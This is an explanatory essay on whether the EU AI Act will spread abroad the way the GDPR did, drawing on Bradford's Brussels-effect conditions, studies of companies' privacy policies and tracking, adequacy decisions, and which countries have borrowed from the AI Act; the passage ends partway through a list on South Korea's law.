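# What the GDPR's Spread Abroad Suggests About the Global Influence of the EU AI Act

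## How EU rules spread abroad, and what the GDPR and the AI Act require

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organisations collect and use information about people, and has applied since May 2018. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets rules for AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. It entered into force in August 2024, though many of its duties start later. Although the EU wrote both laws for its own market, the GDPR changed company practice and legislation in many countries outside the EU, and many people expected the AI Act to have a similar effect.

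That expectation is older than the Act. At the G20 summit in Japan in June 2019, German Chancellor Angela Merkel asked the next European Commission, which proposes EU laws, for AI rules "similar to the General Data Protection Regulation". The US privacy group EPIC quoted her in *At G-20, Merkel Calls for Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2019). Five months later, in *Speech by President-elect von der Leyen in the European Parliament Plenary*, the Commission's incoming president said that with the GDPR "we set the pattern for the world" and that the EU had to do the same with AI (von der Leyen, 2019). She went further than Merkel because she wanted the GDPR's influence abroad as well as a similar law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) treated both speeches as calls for a "GDPR for AI" and forecast that parts of the Act would spread.

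### What counts as a Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect". Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the pull of the EU's market is enough to export its rules, without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. People have since stretched the term to cover almost any way an EU standard turns up abroad. The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf objects to this loose usage in *EU AI Act* and distinguishes four things the term is used to describe.

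An invented company shows how they differ. Suppose a Canadian firm makes software that ranks job applicants.

- It sells the software to a bank in Madrid. The AI Act binds the firm directly, although it has no office in the EU. This is extraterritorial scope: the law applies to organisations based outside the lawmaker's territory.
- It gives its customers in Toronto the same EU-compliant version, although no Canadian law requires that. This is the de facto effect.
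- Canada's parliament passes a law modelled on the AI Act. This is the de jure effect.
- Canada signs an international agreement that contains EU-inspired rules, and then writes them into its own law. Greenleaf's examples of such instruments include the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. International technical standards can work in a similar way.

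Only the two middle cases are a Brussels effect in the sense of rules spreading through the market's pull without a treaty. In the Madrid sale, the firm is legally required to comply. Counting that as voluntary spread would overstate the EU's influence, because every foreign company with EU customers would then be evidence for the theory. The firm's treatment of its customers in Toronto is the test of the de facto effect.

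One of the two middle cases can also occur without the other. Greenleaf points out that Bradford's corporate mechanism did not cause legislatures to adopt large parts of the GDPR. The number of countries with GDPR-like laws is therefore weak evidence about whether companies will extend the AI Act's rules on their own. Bradford does see a link, because companies that already follow EU rules may lobby their home governments to impose the same rules on everyone else.

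### Bradford's five conditions

The EU has this power over only some subjects. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her later book on the theory, Bradford (2021) names five conditions that must all hold.

The market must be large, by which Bradford means a consumer market big and uniform enough that few global companies can do without it. How much a company needs the market depends on the profit it would lose by leaving, so the EU can be indispensable to some companies but not to others.

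A big market gives a government's rules influence abroad only if the government also has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and legal powers to write and enforce workable rules. Bradford treats this capacity as something a government chooses to build and pay for, not as an automatic result of wealth.

The government must also want stringent rules. If other countries' rules are already as strict, a company that meets the EU's rules has no stricter standard to apply abroad. Bradford contrasts the EU with the United States, which has the market and the institutions but has shown little interest in strict regulation since the early 1990s.

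Next, the rules must aim at inelastic targets, meaning targets that cannot move away to escape them. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to people in Germany has to follow the rules that apply in Germany. Capital is more mobile, because investors can move their money to another financial centre if one tightens its rules. Siegmann and Anderljung also apply the idea to demand. If compliance makes an AI product more expensive or less useful and European customers stop buying it, the EU market shrinks and companies have more reason to leave.

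The condition that does most of the work, on Bradford's own account, is non-divisibility. Divisibility is how easily a company can offer one version of a product in the EU and another elsewhere. The other conditions can explain why a company obeys EU rules in the EU. They don't explain why it would treat a customer in Texas the same way. Bradford gives several reasons why a company might not split its product:

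- Legal: some acts are all or nothing. Two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another.
- Technical: the company cannot easily separate its systems by region. Bradford thinks this often holds for data privacy, because the GDPR requires companies to design privacy into their products.
- Economic: the company could make two versions, but would lose the savings that come from making one at scale.

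Siegmann and Anderljung add a mechanism that matters for software, which they call "early forking". Some rules force a company to split the EU and non-EU versions of a product early in development and then do much of the later work twice. A rule about how to train a model could have this effect, but a rule about an on-screen label almost certainly would not.

### The company's choice

These conditions reduce to a company's choice between offering one worldwide version that follows EU rules, offering two versions, and doing no business in the EU. The choice depends on four quantities and on the profit P that the company makes in the EU before it pays for compliance.

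- C is the cost of compliance in the EU.
- D is the cost of differentiation, the extra cost of building and maintaining separate EU and non-EU versions.
- L is the profit the company loses by applying EU rules elsewhere, for instance because it can collect less data.
- G is what it gains in reputation or sales by doing so.

Two versions cost C + D, and one worldwide version costs C + L − G. The company pays C either way, so the worldwide version is cheaper when D is greater than L − G. The company leaves the EU when the cheaper option costs more than the EU is worth to it, that is, when C plus the smaller of D and (L − G) exceeds P.

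The figures below are invented. In every row C = 20, L = 12 and G = 2, so one worldwide version costs 20 + 12 − 2 = 30.

| EU profit (P) | Cost of differentiation (D) | Cost of two versions | Cost of one worldwide version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 30 | Two versions |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 | One worldwide version |
| 25 | 40 | 60 | 30 | Leave the EU |

Only D differs between the first and second rows, yet the rules reach the rest of the world in one and stop at the EU's border in the other. In the third row, the company would lose 5 by staying in the EU market, but if D fell to 5, it could break even by offering two versions. So a product that is easy to split weakens the de facto effect, but it can also keep a company in the EU market that would otherwise leave.

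C does not appear in the comparison between one version and two. An expensive law is no more likely to spread just because it is expensive. What a high C does is push companies out. (In practice C and L often rise together, since a rule that is costly to follow in France is usually costly to follow in Brazil, and a higher L works against the worldwide version.)

If G is larger than L, the company prefers one worldwide version even when splitting the product costs nothing. Bradford allows for this, noting that some firms could divide their products but want a uniform brand, or would hurt their business by telling other customers that Europeans get better treatment. This matters because the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter found the cost mechanism to be weak for privacy, the field that made the theory famous.

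In practice, few companies make the choice once for a whole law. A firm might use the same risk documents everywhere but still switch off a feature for EU users by geofencing, which means treating users differently based on the country they connect from.

### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to handle personal data. It may collect only the data it needs for its stated purpose. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, or to move it to a competitor. The organisation must report most data breaches to a regulator, normally within 72 hours.

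Article 3 of the GDPR, on territorial scope, extends these duties well beyond Europe. They bind any organisation with an establishment in the EU, for data processing connected with that establishment, wherever the processing takes place. They also bind organisations with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor those people's behaviour. The establishment rule also covers data about people outside the EU, so a company that runs its worldwide service from Dublin may owe GDPR protection to a user in Kenya as a matter of law, which would not be a de facto effect. Governments have a separate incentive in the adequacy decision, a Commission finding that lets personal data flow to a country without further safeguards.

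The GDPR's top fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Alston & Bird's *GDPR Pocket Edition* predicted that fines this large, and duties whose details were still unclear, might lead companies to read the law conservatively. If so, companies may have done more than the law requires, and the same could happen with the AI Act.

### What the AI Act requires

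The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data. The AI Act's requirements depend on how risky an AI system is, and most systems are subject to few or none.

The AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Its most extensive product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, including hiring, credit and education. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by those laws, such as medical devices or lifts, can also be high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records and technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. Before sale, they must also put the system through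 a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that high-risk systems would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market under the definition the Commission first proposed.

The Act also imposes transparency duties outside the high-risk category. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have separate duties. They must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Model providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties.

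The AI Act covers providers anywhere that place systems on the EU market, and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), published in the journal Data Protection Ireland, argues that this is much broader than the GDPR's test, under which an outside firm must target people in the EU or monitor them. A company that never seeks European customers might still come under the AI Act because someone in Europe relies on its system's output. The same article notes that an explanatory recital uses narrower wording, covering output "intended to be used" in the EU. A broader legal reach means that more foreign compliance is legally required, and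 less of it can count as a Brussels effect.

Fines for banned practices run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The ceiling for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same ceiling for providers of general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €7 billion for a banned practice and €3 billion for most other breaches of the AI Act, compared with €4 billion under the GDPR. For most duties under the AI Act, a large company's maximum fine is lower than under the GDPR.

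### The timetable after the 2026 delay

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties six days before the first of them were due to begin. The start date for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) both reflect the change, but some press reports still give the original August 2026 date.

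| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on AI practices; duty on staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins for the rules already in application, including those on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems sold before August 2026 to mark their output |
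| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The deadline for older general-purpose models comes from the law firm Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

The EU said the delay was needed because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. It acknowledged in the amendments that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. These problems show a shortfall in regulatory capacity, one of the conditions Bradford's theory requires. It is harder to judge whether the rules have also become less stringent. The amendments softened the duty to train staff and moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, but they also added the new bans.

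Older products get even more time. A high-risk system that was on the EU market before its deadline stays exempt until the provider significantly changes its design, and selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long for software that changes every few weeks. As of December 2026, though, the high-risk duties do not yet bind any company, so any de facto effect they have had comes from firms preparing early. The main place to look for a de facto effect is the duties on general-purpose models, whose enforcement began only in August 2026.

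## What companies outside the EU did in response to the GDPR

### One policy for everyone

In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, Facebook announced new privacy protections for "everyone, no matter where you live". Google revised its privacy policy for users worldwide in May. No law required either company to treat Americans this way. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) recounts that supporters of Bradford's theory took the changes as evidence that large online services find it too costly to treat Europeans and Americans differently.

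Both companies already showed EU and US visitors essentially the same policy before the GDPR, so in 2018 they kept a single policy rather than creating one. Facebook also treated users less uniformly than it had announced. It had said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. EU users did have to opt in, but Facebook turned the feature on automatically for many US users. The US Federal Trade Commission included this in the allegations that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

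Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from a contract with its European subsidiary to one with a US company. Facebook could still offer these users the same privacy policy, but without the link to an EU establishment, European regulators could probably no longer enforce it on their behalf.

Many companies besides these two used a single privacy policy. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, hand-coded the policies on firms' US-facing and EU-facing websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. The sample had 177 firms, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two scholars. The strongest predictor of GDPR-style protections in a firm's US policy was whether the firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that lawyers and privacy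 staff in European offices may share their norms and expertise with American colleagues, which is a different mechanism from cost or consumer demand.

Some of what looks like voluntary spread may be legal caution. An EU office can bring some of a company's foreign customers under the GDPR, and its lawyers might prefer to use one policy for everyone rather than work out which customers are covered. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis tested one kind of caution, the fear that a regulator would punish a firm if its US policy ended up applying to an EU resident. Their findings did not support this explanation.

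Large fines may matter more for how foreign companies treat Europeans. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reports that foreign firms with EU customers sometimes comply better than EU firms do, possibly because the GDPR ties its fines to worldwide revenue. But the law requires this compliance, so it isn't a Brussels effect.

### Separate treatment for EU users

Frankenreiter's own results were much less favourable to the theory. He collected weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were popular US websites whose operators were outside the EU, and 336 were leading sites in Germany and the UK, which was then an EU member.

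Companies treated European users differently from others in several ways. Amazon changed the privacy policy on its European sites on 22 May 2018 but left its American policy unchanged. WhatsApp added a long account of GDPR rights to its German site, while its US policy stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2020. Pinterest had a single policy for all users but offered rights such as correction and deletion only "if you're an EEA user", meaning someone in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask the company to erase their data, but from January 2019 the company offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

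Frankenreiter first used software to measure how much of each policy was new. Between April and July 2018, 178 of the 357 US websites added at least 10% new text, compared with only 20 between November 2017 and February 2018. So the GDPR very likely changed the policies shown to American visitors. But 133 sites added nothing, and only 66 rewrote their policies as heavily as Google and Facebook did. For 67 services, he could compare the policies on the US and European sites. In 33 of these pairs, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European version.

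New text can leave US users with no new rights, as it did at Pinterest. The study therefore also checked 150 US websites by hand against nine GDPR requirements. Seven were user rights, such as deletion, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for EU users, but only 10 did for US users. The average score was 2.98 out of 9 for EU users and 1.23 for US users.

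Frankenreiter writes in his abstract that most US services treat EU and US users differently. In the hand-coded sample, that holds only among the sites that had changed how they treated EU users. Of all 150 sites, 58 (39%) favoured EU users. The other 92 treated both groups alike, mostly by offering little protection to anyone, and at most 10 of them gave everyone the majority of the GDPR's protections.

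### How both studies can be right

The results of the two privacy policy studies are closer than their headlines suggest. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found a single policy at 75% of firms, and Frankenreiter's figures imply equal treatment at 61% of websites (92 of 150). Neither figure measures how many companies gave Americans the GDPR's protections, because a shared policy can still give users unequal rights through a clause like Pinterest's, and equal rights meet the GDPR's standard only if the company met it in the first place. Davis told NYU Law that many US policies still fell short of that standard and that compliance was imperfect even in the EU.

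The samples also differ. Frankenreiter sampled some of the most visited websites in the US, excluding services based in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied a smaller set of firms and found that spillover depended heavily on whether a firm had people in Europe, so a sample with more such firms would show more spillover.

The studies do disagree about cost. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their findings consistent with the idea that firms extend the GDPR because following two standards inside one company is expensive. Frankenreiter tested that idea on the 70 US websites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. If the cost of differentiation were the reason for using one standard, he argued, two patterns should appear:

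- Sites with a larger share of EU visitors should be more likely to use one standard, because they have fewer other users to gain from treating differently.
- Small sites should be more likely to use one standard than big sites. Some of the cost of separating users is the same for any site, while a big site gains more from using its non-EU data freely. In the terms of the company's choice set out earlier, L grows with the site and D grows more slowly.

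Neither pattern appeared. The share of EU visitors made no statistically significant difference, and bigger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. In Frankenreiter's model, an e-commerce site with 22 million monthly visitors and a 10% EU share had a 24% chance of extending its stronger protections to everyone. The chance was 40% for a similar site with 113 million visitors, and 81% for a dating site with 22 million.

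Dating sites probably don't find it harder than other sites to tell users apart, but their customers have unusual reasons to care about privacy, so a gain in reputation or sales (G) is the more natural explanation. For the largest companies, Frankenreiter suggests that consumers may worry more about how powerful firms use their data, or that the firms hoped to persuade US regulators that new privacy laws were unnecessary.

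The cost test has limits, though. It covered only seventy websites, and separating users may get harder as a company grows, particularly if it runs many linked products. Marotta-Wurgler also told NYU Law that firms were more likely to extend the parts of the GDPR that were cheap to follow. That finding fits both studies. A company may reserve an expensive right for Europeans but give a cheap one to everybody, because doing so costs it almost nothing.

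A count of websites also doesn't reflect how many people use each one. By Frankenreiter's count, four of the five biggest online services chose global compliance, so the share of American users who gained something is probably much higher than the share of websites that complied globally. He replies that if these companies can cheaply separate EU users from others, they can also stop complying globally when EU rules become more demanding.

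### From privacy policies to tracking

A privacy policy is only a company's account of what it does with data. Two other studies measured part of what companies actually do by recording when a website connects a visitor's browser to outside companies, such as advertising networks.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. It sorted the sites by where their operators and audiences were, which separates sites the GDPR covers from those it does not. The table shows the estimated change, immediately after the GDPR took effect, in the number of outside domains that each site contacted.

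| Operator | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the test of the de facto effect, and it shows a small drop. The average site in that group had been contacting about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% cut is roughly a third of one domain. The drop was also brief, and by November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of domains that set cookies also returned to its old level, then fell again around October, when Safari and Firefox were starting to block tracking cookies.

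Most of the reduction came from less popular websites, whereas Frankenreiter found that bigger sites were more likely to extend rights to everyone. Liability may explain the difference. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for violations by its outside partners, and Peukert and colleagues argue that if a site can't judge that risk, its best protection is to use fewer partners. Removing a partner from a site usually affects all visitors, while a company can limit a written right to Europeans with one sentence.

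Peukert and colleagues are cautious about claiming that the GDPR caused the changes they found, because they had no group of ordinary websites that the law could not have influenced. Johnson describes this as a general problem in research on the GDPR, because researchers cannot use foreign companies as an unaffected comparison group if those companies apply the law worldwide. Peukert and colleagues also checked piracy websites, which they expected to ignore the GDPR, and found no significant change. Their main data came from servers in California, but data from the browsers of users in the US and the EU led to the same basic conclusion.

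By 2025, popular websites were connecting EU visitors to far fewer trackers by default than visitors from elsewhere. In *Global Web, Local Privacy*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 popular sites from servers in ten countries in January 2025 and compared the 420 that loaded in all ten. Without clicking on any cookie banners, their software recorded an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 from the other eight countries. The average from California was 11.7.

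Cookie banners followed a similar pattern. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues regard the 28% as a moderate Brussels effect. They call the wider pattern a "Brussels shield", meaning that EU law protects people who browse from the EU but does little for people elsewhere, because many sites limit the protection to visitors in the EU.

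Even the 28% probably overstates how far EU protection has spread. Yu and colleagues counted any on-screen notice about data collection as a banner, and privacy laws in the other countries generally require notice too. An American may also get much less privacy than a German from a similar banner. On a sample of 36 sites, ignoring the banner instead of accepting it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in California.

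Websites can now buy geofencing, which lets them treat visitors differently depending on where they are. On 990 of 4,200 visits, Yu and colleagues saw a connection to a location service run by OneTrust, which sells consent-management software. Even a site with few engineers can therefore differentiate between visitors at low cost.

The study cannot prove that EU law caused the difference in tracking. Brazil and South Korea also require consent, but visitors from those countries encountered more trackers than visitors from Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues think that active enforcement in the EU is part of the reason.

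### Companies that withdrew

Some American publishers decided that European readers were not worth the cost of complying with the GDPR. In August 2018, about a third of the 100 largest US newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Dallas Morning News, were blocking visitors from Europe, according to Nieman Lab's *More than 1,000 U.S. News Sites Are Still Unavailable in Europe*. The researcher Joseph O'Connor counted 1,071 news sites that were unavailable in the EU, most of them American, according to TechRadar's *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR*.

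These figures measure only exits from the EU. The newspapers stayed online at home, and Fortune (2018) described them as cutting off Europe instead of changing their privacy practices. Lee Enterprises, a newspaper group, told Nieman Lab it had no plans to comply because its sites would not draw enough European visitors. Its EU profit (P) was presumably close to zero, so almost any compliance cost was too high. The New York Times, the Washington Post and CNN, which have far more readers abroad, remained available in the EU.

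A year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of US news sites still blocked EU visitors and another 9% gave them a limited service, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (2019). The figures came from Top10VPN, which reviews software for getting around such blocks and so had a commercial interest in the subject.

The reported withdrawal of mobile apps was much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave. It also estimated that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR took effect. The apps that left appear to have exited altogether, since they disappeared from the store itself.

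Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) responded that the estimate of departures was probably too high. They said that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, and that other changes in the Play Store might explain the departures better. The objection is serious because developers abandon apps for many reasons, and a before-and-after comparison needs an estimate of how many apps would have left anyway.

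If the GDPR did push apps out of the store worldwide, that was not a de facto effect, because users outside the EU lost products without gaining any of the law's protections. A developer might remove an app entirely when it earns too little anywhere to pay for compliance or a separate European version.

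## Why governments copied the GDPR, and whether they are copying the AI Act

### What the counts of privacy laws show

The GDPR's influence looks much stronger in other countries' laws than in how companies treat their foreign customers. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*, counted every country that had enacted such a law by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have done so since Sweden enacted the first in 1973, and the average since 2020 is 5.4.

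Other counts are lower. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* gives the total kept by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The gap is probably due to different definitions. The IAPP counts only comprehensive national laws already in effect, which excludes the United States, whose privacy laws are state or sectoral. Greenleaf counts laws as soon as a country enacts them.

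Whichever total is right, most of these countries had a privacy law before the GDPR applied. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) cites an earlier census by Greenleaf that counted 120 countries with such laws by February 2017, about 70% of the 2025 total.

Many of these governments drew on older European texts. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its data protection treaty, Convention 108, for signature in 1981. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, already contained many of the same principles. Laws that governments passed to carry out Convention 108 don't count as a Brussels effect, because they followed from a treaty.

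In 2012, four years before the EU adopted the GDPR, Greenleaf compared 33 privacy laws from outside Europe. He looked for ten elements, such as an independent regulator and limits on sending data abroad, that set European law apart from looser international guidelines. Nineteen of the 33 laws had at least seven of the ten, a similarity the GDPR cannot have caused. Governments facing the same problem may write similar laws without copying, but seven shared elements would be a lot to attribute to coincidence.

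Counting countries can also understate the GDPR's influence, because it misses governments that amended existing laws. Malaysia amended its law in 2024 to require companies to report data breaches within 72 hours and to appoint data protection officers. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey note that both changes match the GDPR. The 1995 Directive had no 72-hour deadline, so Malaysia very likely took the number from the GDPR. Some borrowing started before the GDPR was law. Schwartz quotes a 2018 speech in which Greenleaf said that countries outside Europe had enacted ideas from the drafts, such as the right to move one's data to a competitor.

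Copying the text doesn't guarantee the same protection, as the heavy tracking of web users in Brazil and South Korea showed.

According to Schwartz, the European model appealed to other governments because many people outside Europe came to agree with its aims and because it was easy to copy. A single general law covered both businesses and public bodies, and a legislature could adopt it without much redesign. The EU had chosen this form to reconcile its own members' privacy laws, a problem that dated from the 1970s, and not with foreign governments in mind.

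### What a country gains from an adequacy decision

Governments also had a commercial reason to follow the EU. Since 1995, EU law has restricted exports of personal data, so that companies can't escape the rules by moving data abroad. An adequacy decision lifts the restriction for a whole country.

Without an adequacy decision, a company needs another legal tool for each flow of data. It can sign standard contractual clauses, terms the Commission has approved in advance. A multinational can also write binding corporate rules for its own offices and ask a European regulator to approve them. Schwartz reports that companies generally find both tools costly and inflexible. Binding corporate rules are too expensive for almost all firms except large multinationals.

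The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* and Schwartz's article together describe the procedure:

1. The country shows that it protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The Commission examines the privacy law and how the country applies it, but also the rule of law, respect for human rights and whether an independent regulator exists.
2. The Commission proposes a decision, usually after long talks with the government.
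3. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, gives its opinion.
4. Representatives of the EU countries approve the proposal, and the Commission adopts it.
5. Companies can then send personal data to that country from the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as if it were staying inside the EU.
6. The Commission reviews the decision periodically. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can ask the Commission to amend or withdraw a decision that exceeds its powers, and the EU's Court of Justice can annul it.

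The review can involve several bodies. The Commission published its first report on South Korea in July 2026, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its own statement that November.

Seventeen adequacy decisions are in place as of December 2026. They cover Andorra, Argentina, Brazil, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Israel, the Isle of Man, Japan, Jersey, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Uruguay, the United States (only for companies that join a special scheme) and one international body, the European Patent Organisation. The Commission added the Patent Organisation in July 2025 and Brazil in January 2026, and renewed the UK's decision in December 2025.

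Brazil recognised the EU's protections in return, and the EDPB had stressed how closely Brazilian law follows the GDPR, according to *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026). *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement* (Duball) reports that the decision was part of a wider trade partnership. Kenya may be next. It has concluded negotiations with the EU, according to *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (Capital FM, 2026). The *Joint press statement* (McGrath and Kassait, 2026) calls the planned arrangement the first between the EU and an African country.

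The hope of an adequacy decision can't explain most of the world's privacy laws. Excluding the EU's members and close neighbours, well over a hundred countries on Greenleaf's list have a privacy law but no decision. Some may be hoping for one, but many evidently wanted a law for other reasons.

### How Japan and the United States got access

Schwartz thinks Bradford's picture of an EU acting alone misdescribes how privacy law spread between governments, and Japan is his main example.

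In 2014 Greenleaf described Japan's privacy law as a set of "ritual observances" and found no evidence that anyone enforced it. Japan amended the law heavily in 2015, giving people more rights and its regulator more power. The amendments also restricted transfers of data to countries with weaker protection, which was a European idea. Talks with the EU began in January 2017 and produced an agreement in principle in July 2018, the same day the two sides signed a large trade agreement. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in January 2019.

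The EU didn't make Japan copy the GDPR. Where gaps remained between Japanese law and the GDPR, Japan's regulator issued binding supplementary rules, several of which protect only data that arrives from the EU. For example, Japanese law had a shorter list of sensitive data, so the rules add a person's sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership. This extra protection doesn't cover data that a company collects from Japanese customers in Japan.

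Japan also benefited, because for the first time each side recognised the other's protections. Although the EU could block the flow of data, Schwartz argues that it used this leverage flexibly and that Japan's government shaped the result. Japan passed its main reform the year before the EU adopted the GDPR, so the reform was largely a response to the older Directive and the prospect of a deal.

The United States got access to European data with far less change to its law. In the late 1990s, the Clinton administration and the leading technology companies opposed a general privacy law and preferred self-regulation. In 2000, the United States and the EU agreed on Safe Harbor, a list of privacy principles that American companies could choose to follow. Companies that signed up could receive European data, and Congress didn't have to pass a law.

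This approach was weak in court. The Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, an article by Schrems's campaign group noyb, attributes the rulings to US surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies against them. Each time, the Commission negotiated a replacement. The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

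That framework is also being challenged. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC. The EDPB has asked the Commission to review the arrangement. Officials on both sides replied in November that the FTC can still enforce the promises. Schrems is preparing another challenge, and a French member of parliament, Philippe Latombe, has an appeal pending.

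A large economy can get access for its companies for decades without copying the EU's law, although it may have to renegotiate every few years. Smaller countries probably can't, because few of them matter enough to European companies for the Commission to negotiate a third deal after the EU's top court had struck down the first two.

### The AI Act offers governments no comparable reward

The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions. Suppose a Brazilian company sells hiring software to an employer in Munich. Because the EU has recognised Brazil's privacy law as adequate, the employer can send applicants' data to São Paulo without extra contracts. But the company's duties under the AI Act would be the same whether Brazil passed an identical AI law, a much weaker one or none. An identical law would only spare the company from learning two sets of rules.

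The nearest equivalent is Article 39 of the AI Act, which allows testing bodies in a foreign country to carry out conformity assessments if that country has an agreement with the EU. But a country qualifies by making the agreement, not by copying the Act. Such an agreement would also help few exporters, because providers can assess most high-risk systems themselves.

Companies could still lobby their home governments for EU-style AI laws, as Bradford's theory allows. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so few companies have compliance costs that would give them a reason to do so.

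### Which countries have borrowed from the AI Act

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act, and that Peru had already passed two AI laws that echo the EU's approach. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had all chosen lighter rules.

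Even that short list overstates the AI Act's influence. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Peru passed its first AI law in July 2023, a year before the EU adopted the final AI Act, so it could only have borrowed from the EU's drafts. CEPA also reports doubts about whether Peru has the regulators to enforce its law.

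South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026, shows how selective a government can be. Like the EU, South Korea singles out a class of sensitive systems, which it calls "high-impact", and requires transparency. According to CEPA, it left out most of what makes the AI Act demanding:

- Developers submit a risk review to the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. The law does not require the AI Act's extensive technical file or checks before sale.
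- It has no outright bans like the EU's ban on social scoring.
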